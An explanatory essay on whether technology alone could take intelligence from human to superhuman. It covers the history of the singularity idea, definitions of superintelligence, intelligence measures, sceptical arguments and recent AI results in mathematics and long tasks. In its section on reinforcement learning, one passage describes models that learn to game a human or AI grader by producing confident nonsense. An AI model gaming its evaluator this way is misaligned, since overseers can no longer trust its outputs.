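# The singularity: can technology alone take intelligence from human to superhuman?

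## What is the singularity, and what would "technology alone" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical leap from human intelligence to an intelligence far beyond it, after which nobody could foresee the course of human affairs. Most people who expect the leap think it will come from artificial intelligence (AI), particularly from machines that design successively better machines. Doubters think it would need something that no machine has, or that it would stall without a steady supply of chips, money and human judgement. The idea is about seventy years old, and for most of that time it was discussed mainly by a few mathematicians, science-fiction writers and futurists. In 2026 several leaders of AI companies announced that the singularity had begun.

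### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of computing who died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote it, and the American Mathematical Society published it in 1958. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people knew it would have to stop. The metaphor comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, often because it goes to infinity. Ulam's account of the conversation is one sentence long and doesn't mention thinking machines.

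The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defining it as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

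Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build this machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. He was more accurate about the design. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. He declined to guess how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

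Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, made the singularity a subject in its own right. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and professed surprise in advance if it came before 2005 or after 2030. (He had tried the idea out ten years earlier in the magazine *Omni*; Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists that piece as "my first in-print fling at the Singularity".) The 1993 paper gives four routes:

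- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, "wake up" as one superhuman entity.
- The connection between person and computer becomes so close that one could reasonably call the user superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Only the first route relies on a machine alone. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely the easier route, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans.

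Vinge's singularity requires a superhuman intellect, by whatever route it arises. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, which Vinge thought would bring only a glut of technical riches, however fast it came. In his view, an intelligence greater than ours would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligences, until "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

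The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) describes the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. It predicts that machines will match human intelligence within 25 years, "soar past it" as information technology keeps accelerating, and finally merge with us through tiny robots in our bodies and brains. The sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), keeps to that timetable, with AI passing human levels by the end of this decade, becoming superintelligent during the 2030s, and connecting directly to human brains by 2045.

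Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, collected announcements of the singularity for *Fortune* magazine. Elon Musk made one in January, Sam Altman of OpenAI in July, and the founders of the payments company Stripe in August. The Stripe founders told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on the first of January. They cited a more than twofold rise in the number of companies incorporating through one of Stripe's services, and a rise of half in new sign-ups in a year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke to the International Monetary Fund in October. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, pointed to AI's part in solving long-open mathematical problems, designing viruses and running laboratory equipment, and described the singularity as AI speeding up science until people struggle to keep up.

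Clark quoted Vinge in support, but Clark sets a lower standard for the singularity. Science could speed up greatly, and new companies could form in record numbers, without any intellect far above the human one. Vinge called that outcome the glut of riches. So one can accept every fact that Clark and Stripe cite and still hold that intelligence has not gone from human to superhuman.

### Three claims in one word

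The term "the singularity" combines three claims: that machines will reach general human ability, that they will then improve themselves faster and faster, and that the result will be a break in history after which present experience is no guide.

People often argue for one of these claims and take the others as settled, although one can be true without the others. Machines might become as good as people at research, but if new ideas kept getting harder to find, as they have for people, progress would continue without an explosion. Or machines might improve themselves at a growing pace that starts slowly enough for people to see what is coming and adjust. The conversation that Ulam reported included only the break in history.

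Vinge said the second claim depends on the first. If the people who doubted that machines could think were right, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the increasingly complex design work behind it. We would have very powerful computers but no way to improve them further.

In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related complaint about the people who use the word, whom he divided into three schools. Kurzweil's school holds that technology accelerates along smooth curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Vinge's holds that one would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as one would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, to know its next move. Good's school, to which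 Yudkowsky belonged, holds that each improvement in intelligence sets off more than one further improvement, like a nuclear chain reaction.

These positions support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. Someone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is forecasting what Vinge's school thinks nobody can forecast. They are also assuming that the smarter minds would not change the speed of progress, while Good's central claim is that they would raise it. Anyone who cites Kurzweil's curves as evidence for Good's explosion has to explain why the curves should hold until the explosion but not after it.

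*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads to it, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the process.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next. (Zhang and colleagues use the term more strictly, requiring the system to get better at improving itself and not only at its tasks.) This feedback from AI capability to AI research and back is commonly called "the loop" for short. An intelligence explosion happens if the loop runs fast enough for machines to quickly surpass human intelligence.

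AI self-improvement can occur without causing an intelligence explosion. Clark reports that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years, and some of that code goes into the next model. Self-improvement is therefore already happening to some degree, but it may be too weak to cause an explosion. A sudden leap could also happen without self-improvement. The introductory site AISafety.info notes that Yudkowsky now thinks human researchers might make big enough jumps in capability to get there before self-improvement takes hold.

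### Narrow, general and superintelligent

A narrow system performs well on one kind of task and poorly outside it. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could not play draughts. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all domains.

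The middle term, AGI, is ambiguous. Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday that with AGI "basically a computer can do anything a human can do", but no single person can do all of that. A machine that matched a skilled chemist at chemistry and a skilled lawyer at law would already have a wider range than anyone alive. Good's ultraintelligent machine is more capable still, since it surpasses the cleverest person at everything, including machine design. His argument starts from that machine and does not explain how anyone would get to it from AGI. The philosopher David Chalmers later rebuilt the argument to include that step.

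### Two kinds of agency

Some critics of the singularity object that machines are not agents, or not agents of the right kind. Judging this objection requires distinguishing two senses of "agent".

Functional agency is the selection of actions that bring about a goal, wherever the goal came from. A thermostat has very little of it. It switches the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when the room is warm enough, but a person chose that temperature. A chess program has much more. It searches through millions of positions and finds moves its programmers would never have thought of. But its goal also came from outside, and nothing bad happens to the program if it loses. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) similarly defines intelligent behaviour as complex behaviour "that is conducive to reaching goals".

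Organismic agency is the capacity of a living thing to set and pursue its own goals, grounded in keeping itself alive. For example, a bacterium in sugary water swims straight while the sugar gets more concentrated, and tumbles and sets off in a new direction when the concentration drops. This kind of control is closer to the thermostat's than to the chess program's, but nobody set the bacterium's goal for it. Sugar is good for the bacterium because the bacterium is continually making itself (biologists call this autopoiesis), needs sugar to keep doing so, and dies if it fails.

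So the chess program has far more functional agency than the bacterium but no organismic agency. People disagree about whether lacking organismic agency would stop a machine from designing a better machine, and the definitions alone are not enough to settle the question.

Operating independently of people is different from having goals of one's own. A thermostat can run for years in an empty house without developing any goals. Müller similarly distinguishes two notions of autonomy. The engineer's notion is the degree to which a system operates without human control, while the philosopher's is a much stronger kind, on which responsibility and personhood depend.

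### Three readings of "technology alone"

Could technology alone take intelligence from human to superhuman? The answer depends on what "alone" excludes, and there are at least three candidates.

(a) *No living agency.* On this reading, technology does it alone if a mechanism is enough, without the kind of agency living things have. People may still help the machine as much as they like. The question is whether getting from one level of intelligence to the next ever requires something only organisms have, which is mostly a matter for philosophy and biology. This question matters most for the first of Vinge's routes, because the other three include living people.

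(b) *No human direction.* The process must run without people choosing its goals or judging its results. Whether it does so is largely a question of fact, and the facts change from month to month. InternetUA's *Технологічна сингулярність вже поруч* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on one by the American outlet Axios, said that as of August 2026 people still set the research goals, checked the results and ran the infrastructure for training the leading models.

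(c) *No growing supplies from outside.* The process must run without a growing supply of chips, energy, money and experiments from outside. Every computer needs electricity, so the test is whether each round of improvement needs more than the last. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, sorts the possibilities by how much of the supply chain AI would have to improve. A software explosion needs only better software, written by AI. An "AI-technology" explosion needs AI to improve chip designs as well, and a "full-stack" explosion needs it to improve chip production too. A process could therefore pass this test either by getting more out of the chips it has or by taking over the factories that make them.

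The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, shows how the answers can differ. Zhang and colleagues count it among the systems that modify themselves most deeply. It is not alive and has no stake in its own survival, so a mechanism is enough for self-improvement on a small scale. But it still needs human direction. Zhang and colleagues point out that it depends on outside benchmarks and human-designed criteria to determine which changes are improvements. It also needs outside supplies, because it rewrites only the code around a language model, while the model and the chips it runs on come from elsewhere.

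If the Darwin Gödel Machine also wrote good benchmarks for itself, people would have much less to do with judging its results, but it would still need the same model and chips. An enthusiast who points to the code it wrote for itself and a sceptic who points to the model it borrowed could both be right, because they are answering different questions.

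## Would a superhuman intelligence differ from ours in kind or only in degree?

It helps to know what superhuman intelligence might be before asking whether technology alone could produce it. It might be our own kind of thinking, only faster or in greater quantity, or a kind of thinking that no person could follow, however long they took.

### Faster, more numerous or better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated these possibilities in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion guide to the relevant chapter, summarises his three forms:

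- A *speed* superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster.
- A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Adding more of them, or organising them better, improves it.
- A *quality* superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, and it need not be faster than they are.

Bostrom counts a system as a collective superintelligence only if, in the EA Forum's wording, the whole system vastly outperforms every current cognitive system across many very general domains. A looser definition would include any large company. The quality form is harder to define. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", which repeats the word that needs explaining.

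Suppose a proof would take one very good mathematician twenty years. A mind a thousand times faster would finish it in about a week. So would a thousand copies of the mathematician thinking at ordinary speed, if the work split cleanly into a thousand parts. If every step depended on the one before, the copies would still need twenty years. A different mind, no faster than the mathematician, might see in one afternoon a way of setting up the problem that neither the fast mind nor the thousand copies would ever have found.

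In a laboratory, the copies do better than the fast mind. While a bacterial culture grows for twelve hours, the fast mind waits 500 days by its own clock, but the copies can start a thousand cultures the same evening. However, identical copies probably share the same blind spots, and the philosopher Toby Ord warns that more AI labour is not the same as smarter AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, treats how much a group of near-identical language models can gain from working together as an open question.

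Only the mind that had the insight in an afternoon seems to differ from ours in kind. A sceptic could dispute even that, because the insight may have been a very fast search that nobody observed.

### Intelligence as a number

If every mind had a place on a single scale, a superintelligence would just be a mind with a higher score. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a scale in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They began with an informal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

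Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the whole history so far and picks the next action.
- μ is an environment, meaning a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward. A game, an exam or a job can be an environment, and its rewards define the goal.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
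- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the sum, which halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

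Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and the machine is useless in the others. A crude learner does better. It records which actions have been rewarded after which observations, and nine times out of ten it takes the one that looks best. A learner that also plans one move further ahead does better still. In Legg and Hutter's example of a playground slide, resting at the bottom gives a small reward each turn. Climbing gives none, but the ride down that follows gives sixteen times as much as a turn of resting. The learner that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, except when it occasionally climbs at random.

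Planning ahead is a new ability, not a faster version of what the learner at the bottom of the slide does, yet the formula shows the difference only as extra reward in some environments. The measure therefore converts differences in kind into differences of degree. Someone who accepts that intelligence forms a continuum in this sense can still believe that a mind higher up would have abilities we lack altogether.

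At the top of the scale is a theoretical agent that Hutter named AIXI. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No program can work out K in general, so no computer could run AIXI and nobody can calculate any agent's exact score. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) identifies finding a computable substitute for K as the key challenge.

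The number also depends on the choice of programming language (strictly, the "reference machine"), because that choice affects the length of the shortest program. Legg and Hutter reply that switching languages changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator program. That is true, but the constant appears in an exponent, so a translator 100 bits long could change the relative weight of two environments by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial". The whole weighting also relies on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of it. The measure is useful for thinking about general ability, but it is a poor way to rank two real systems.

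### Smarter than an organisation

Genewein and colleagues use the scale in roughly that way, though Legg and Hutter are among the report's fourteen authors, so their use of it isn't independent support. They define AGI as a system about as intelligent as a median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as a system clearly above that level on virtually all tasks people care about. To avoid arguing about where an individual ends and a collective begins, they require a superintelligence to outperform human groups too. It should reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

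The imaginary experts have only the technology and knowledge of 2010. Genewein and colleagues point out that without a limit like this, people could always match a superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer.

This definition deliberately leaves open how the system achieves superior performance. A million human-level systems organised into a superb research institute would qualify, even if no member were a genius. In Bostrom's terms, the institute would be a collective superintelligence, and perhaps only that kind.

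The report also raises the possibility, without forecasting it, that AI will bring a series of transformations rather than the one big step people usually picture at the arrival of AGI. The reasoning is that nothing special happens to the underlying trends at the human level. Several routes upward (more computing power, new algorithms, larger groups of agents, recursive self-improvement) can run in parallel, each with its own obstacles. Progress can also be uneven across tasks, and the first AGI will already be superhuman at many of them. Some of the changes don't require smarter machines. If the cost of computing fell fourfold a year, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand in ten years, and what only a few laboratories can do now would become an everyday service.

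### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a superhuman intelligence could differ from ours only in having more speed and memory. Any universal computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that people are universal in a further sense. They can come to understand anything that has an explanation, because they create explanations by guessing and criticising, and that process has no built-in limit. If another mind could understand something we never could, part of the world would be closed to explanation for us, and Deutsch compares believing this to believing in the supernatural. He adds that people can get more speed and memory by using computers.

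It is fairly safe to assume that a superior mind's thinking would be computable. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, goes further and assumes that everything in nature, including human minds, is computable. A person with enough time could then work through the superior mind's program with pencil and paper, though a trillion steps at one per second would take almost 32,000 years. It is much less certain that the person would understand the program, since they could reach the right answer without understanding any of it.

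Deutsch could say that the person would understand it once somebody explained it properly. That may be true, but it assumes that every truth has an explanation short enough for a person to follow in a lifetime, and the universality of computers doesn't establish this. Deutsch and Bostrom could both be right, because Deutsch is talking about what people can do in principle, while Bostrom's quality superintelligence does what they can't do in practice.

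Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind report, has almost the opposite worry to Deutsch's view. He suspects that systems trained mainly on human writing may surpass us only in speed and memory, because they inherit our concepts and can't form new ones from raw experience. The report calls this the abstraction barrier and illustrates it with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models get, but the text contains only what people knew before Newton. According to the report, the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. That sounds right, but no person of the time did it either. Getting there took generations of physicists, instruments and arguments, so a fair test would give the model those as well.

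### How much room is there above us?

Someone who rejects Deutsch's argument might still think human intelligence is already near the limit of what is possible. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, describes three levels of intelligence: acting rationally here and now, learning over a lifetime, and the full human range that includes language, feelings and social life. Each level is an ideal that people only approximate, and a superhuman intelligence would come closer to it. An "intelligence singularity" would need each generation of machines to improve on the last by a percentage that never shrinks. Rosenbloom doubts there is enough headroom to sustain this beyond a small number of generations.

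The doubt depends on how close people already are to the ideal. If they are halfway there and each generation is 10 per cent better than the last, the seventh generation reaches 97 per cent of the ideal and the eighth would have to pass 100. If they are only a millionth of the way there, the same rate can continue for 144 generations. Rosenbloom doesn't estimate how close people are, and it's hard to see how anyone could.

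Hutter complicates this with an imagined world that consists only of chess, where perfect play scores 1 and the best program at time *t* scores *t*. The score rises to 1 and stops. If the same programs are instead measured by 1/(1 − score), a score of 0.999 becomes 1,000, and the measure goes to infinity as the score approaches 1. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, although only the units have changed. So we can't say what percentage better one intelligence is than another until someone justifies a scale, which is as much a problem for Rosenbloom's definition as for people who draw exploding curves.

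A ceiling on intelligence may also matter less than it seems. Hutter notes that when two nearly perfect agents compete, a tiny advantage might decide which survives. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an explosion could level off well below any ultimate limit, so that limit is a poor guide to where machines would stop.

Some doubt that there is much room for intelligence above the human level. Bostrom replies that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled that niche because we got there first (quoted in organism.earth's Bostrom collection). This is a good reason to doubt that evolution stopped at the maximum, but we can't infer from it how far above us the maximum is.

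### Intelligence and its situation

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made another argument against a single scale of intelligence in the essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is always tied to a particular body, environment, upbringing and set of problems. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body, at the bottom of the sea, would last more than a few days. He also argued that most of what we call human intelligence is outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. On this view, improving the brain alone would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

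Genewein and colleagues also think that culture did more than genes to make people more capable in the recent past. They give the division of labour as a separate cause, since Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt to survive, even with all the right books.

But Chollet's argument works best against an isolated brain, which nobody is proposing to build. AI systems train on the output of the same civilisation that he credits with our intelligence. They use its tools and can pass what they learn to one another far faster than people can, so their situation can improve along with their software. The argument does show that a superintelligence would depend on its surroundings, including experiments that can't be rushed, but not that those surroundings would hold it to our level.

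Chollet later made the claim more precise without withdrawing it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills over a given range of tasks, allowing for what the system already knew and how much practice it had. This definition still ties intelligence to a range of tasks, but under it a machine could be more intelligent than a person. The puzzles published with the paper, ARC-AGI, became a well-known test of whether AI can handle unfamiliar problems. In 2025 Chollet co-founded a company, Ndea, to build AGI, which is consistent with his 2017 essay because he had objected there to an intelligence explosion and not to intelligent machines.

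### The chimpanzee argument

People who expect a difference in kind often answer these doubts by comparing us with chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same sort of cells, firing at much the same speed. Yet a chimpanzee can't learn calculus, however long we spend teaching it. If a fairly modest change in the brain enabled us to learn calculus, another such change might enable a mind to understand things that we can't.

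People twenty thousand years ago had brains like ours and no calculus, so the difference between a chimpanzee and a physicist reflects culture as well as brains. Bostrom attributes most of the human advantage to the brain, because even isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, without access to our giant collective intelligence, far outdo other animals. That seems right as far as it goes. Researchers have raised chimpanzees in human homes, surrounded by human culture, and the animals never learned to hold a conversation. But while the brain explains why we can take part in culture at all, calculus and spacecraft came from thousands of years of taking part in it.

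Deutsch's better reply is that chimpanzees and humans are on opposite sides of a threshold that nobody can cross twice. A computer either is universal or isn't, and no machine is *more* universal than a laptop. If understanding works the same way, the step from ape to human is no evidence about whether a further step is possible.

People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, in neither case merely because they are faster. Hutter sees no good reason why this series should end with us. The series makes a single threshold look less natural but doesn't rule one out, because every point in it is at or below the human level. It does show that brains running at similar speeds can differ enormously in what they can understand, so speed can't be all there is to intelligence. We can only guess whether further gains of this kind are possible above the human level, but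 Hutter's guess seems more reasonable than the assumption that we happen to be the last step.

### Speed from the inside and the outside

Hutter separates an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources. An old argument, which he traces to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, shows how speed could explode without any gain in intelligence. Suppose computing speed doubles for every two years of research, and the researchers are AIs of fixed intelligence running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three. The infinite series fits into four years, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

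Hutter considers how extra computing power would affect minds living in a simulated world. If it speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, they notice only that the world outside seems to slow down and finally stop. The people outside would look slower to them, "but not dumber". If the power goes into adding more inhabitants, society may invent things faster, but no individual becomes more intelligent. The extra power makes a difference to an individual's intelligence only when the thinker speeds up and the surroundings don't. The thinker then has more time to reflect on each observation and should decide better, although there may be a limit to how much anyone can learn from a fixed amount of information.

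Outside observers would see activity that becomes too fast to follow and might eventually look like noise, since perfectly compressed data are indistinguishable from random data. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable to both participants and outsiders. He admits that these scenarios are caricatures. Real AI systems aren't sealed off from the world, and people can inspect the proofs, drugs and programs they produce. Still, many impressive results in quick succession would be poor evidence that anything had become more intelligent rather than just faster.

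### What is left of the "leap"

If Deutsch is right, the singularity would be a change of pace. So much might happen in a month that human affairs would become impossible to foresee, but people could in principle catch up with all of it afterwards. On the continuum view, intelligence increases by degrees, though perhaps very steeply, and someone has to choose where "superhuman" begins, as DeepMind did by setting its threshold at tens of thousands of experts. Rosenbloom's doubt allows for a small advance beyond human intelligence that soon reaches a limit. On Chollet's view, any leap will be made by a whole civilisation that includes machines. Only a quality superintelligence would make the leap that Vinge had in mind, where we couldn't foresee what comes next because we couldn't understand it even after it had happened.

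According to Hutter, if machines differed from us only in speed and available information, and we were not too far below the upper limit of intelligence, people could record what the machines did, play it back in slow motion and understand it. This could serve as a test. If the best human experts had the recording and unlimited time but still couldn't see why the machines' actions worked, that would be evidence of a difference in kind. Mathematicians could start with the recent AI proofs, which they can read as slowly as they like.

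## Does success at narrow tasks show that a general superhuman machine will follow?

Machines overtook people at arithmetic long ago, then at chess and Go, and by 2026 they were solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Many people conclude that the rest is only a matter of time. In steps, the inference is:

1. Machines surpass people at one intellectual task after another.
2. The intellectual tasks that people do either form a finite list or draw on a common core of ability.
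3. So a machine that surpasses people at all of them will come.

Few people now dispute that machines keep overtaking humans at particular tasks. The argument depends on the claim about the list and the core, and the two halves of that claim aren't equally strong. Suppose the list is finite and engineers work through it, building ten thousand narrow systems that are each superhuman at one task. Somebody would still have to notice what needed doing, choose which systems to use and combine their results. The list also keeps growing, with additions such as debugging software, which nobody did in 1900.

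The argument would be much stronger if the same ability lay behind chess, law and chemistry. A gain in one would then be evidence of gains in the others, and nobody would have to check each field separately. The argument would then depend on whether the skills machines have acquired so far carry over to other fields.

### The monkey and the moon

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation, gave the name "first-step fallacy" to inferring eventual success from a promising start. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the term, and his *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) argues that limited early success is no basis for predicting eventual success, because there may be a serious obstacle ahead that nobody has noticed. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the inference to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing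 on the moon.

Climbing a tree did bring the monkey several metres closer to the moon, but climbing could never get it there, because no tree is tall enough and better climbing doesn't lead to rockets. So the objection applies when the method behind an early success can't reach the goal however much it is improved, and the early success alone doesn't show whether that is the case.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, updated the argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She called it a fallacy to think that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, and noted that people had hailed Deep Blue, Watson (the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*) and GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) as first steps toward general intelligence. Like Dreyfus, she thought the overlooked obstacle was common sense. The summary of her talk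 in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) suggests that the mistake comes easily because we say a program "reads" when it extracts facts from a text, and then credit it with everything else a human reader does.

Both arguments predate the systems people now apply them to. Dreyfus died in 2017, and Mitchell was writing nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. Later systems are evidence against their claims about common sense, at least for problems that can be put into words. In 1960 Bar-Hillel argued that no program could interpret the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for a toy box. A reader has to know roughly how big things are to see that the pen is a playpen. Current chatbots can interpret this sentence and many variations on it.

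Mitchell's three examples have also had different outcomes. Deep Blue and Watson led to nothing much more general. GPT-3's basic design, with far more computing power and one large addition to the training, led to the systems that now prove theorems and write software. The people who called GPT-3 a first step were right, although its success at the time didn't prove it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) renews the objection for the current generation. It argues that scale alone can't close the gap between narrow and general, and that good benchmark scores don't show how much people tuned the systems for each task.

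### The record in mathematics

Machines have improved fastest at mathematics, and their progress changed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's mind about superintelligence. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that in 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 it could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 it began solving open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though sceptics could still say that nobody had tried very hard to solve them.

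In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute set seven such problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that a smooth outside force can drive the speeds in the equations to infinity. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If they all worked throughout, one agent would need about a century of continuous work to match their 880,000 hours.

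The agents' share of the idea is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with extensive help from AI, that the speeds can become infinite with no outside force. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, appeared the same month and was also made with AI.

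Models also exceeded expectations on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard original problems whose answers a computer can check. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, had predicted that models would solve 32 per cent of the problems by the end of 2026. In an October review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd reported that they had reached 94 per cent by September.

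These successes are mostly in solving mathematical problems, not posing them. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, finds "very little evidence" that AI systems "can ask powerful questions" or discover important new fields. Patel replies, correctly, that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either, which counts against the view that hard problems require those abilities. But people had chosen that problem and stated it exactly 26 years earlier.

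### Learning from a checker

The large addition to GPT-3's training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and learns from rewards. In mathematics and programming the rewards can come from verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose answers a computer can check as right or wrong. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works roughly like this:

1. Engineers start with a language model that has already learned to predict text, so it knows a lot and can write a passable attempt at most problems.
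2. They collect problems that come with an automatic checker. For a sum this is the known answer, for a program a set of tests, and for a proof a proof checker such as Lean.
3. The model makes several attempts at each problem, say sixteen, with some randomness so that they differ.
4. The checker gives each attempt a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong.
5. A training program compares each attempt with the average for that problem. If four of the sixteen are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt is 0.75 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below.
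6. The program adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to those differences. Then it moves on to more problems, and to harder ones as the model improves.

Training reinforces any approach that works, even one no person has ever used, so nobody has to show the model how to solve a problem. But the method needs some successful attempts. When all sixteen attempts at a problem fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

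Success at these tasks depends on a fast, accurate checker. A computer can mark a million short proofs overnight, but judging a single choice of research direction may take a year, and experts may still disagree. Engineers can replace the checker with human raters or a second model, but the first model then learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly, which may include confident nonsense. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people or machines aim at it. So the gains are concentrated where checking is easy. A checker also helps after training, because 10,000 agents can try thousands of bad ideas without a mathematician having to read any of them.

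This makes the first-step objection more precise. Machines may have become very good at tasks where a checker can test the answer, but a general superhuman machine would also need to be good at tasks without one. Evidence that both kinds of task draw on a common core of ability has to come from tasks that can't be checked this way, or at least from borderline cases.

### Longer tasks and fuzzier ones

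The best-known measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first times skilled professionals on most of the tasks. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer for humans. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

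The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. By 2026 they had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. An update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that call for judgement.

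The earlier trend has continued with longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), Faisal relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would take about twenty months to reach tasks that take a person a working year, which is about fifty times as long.

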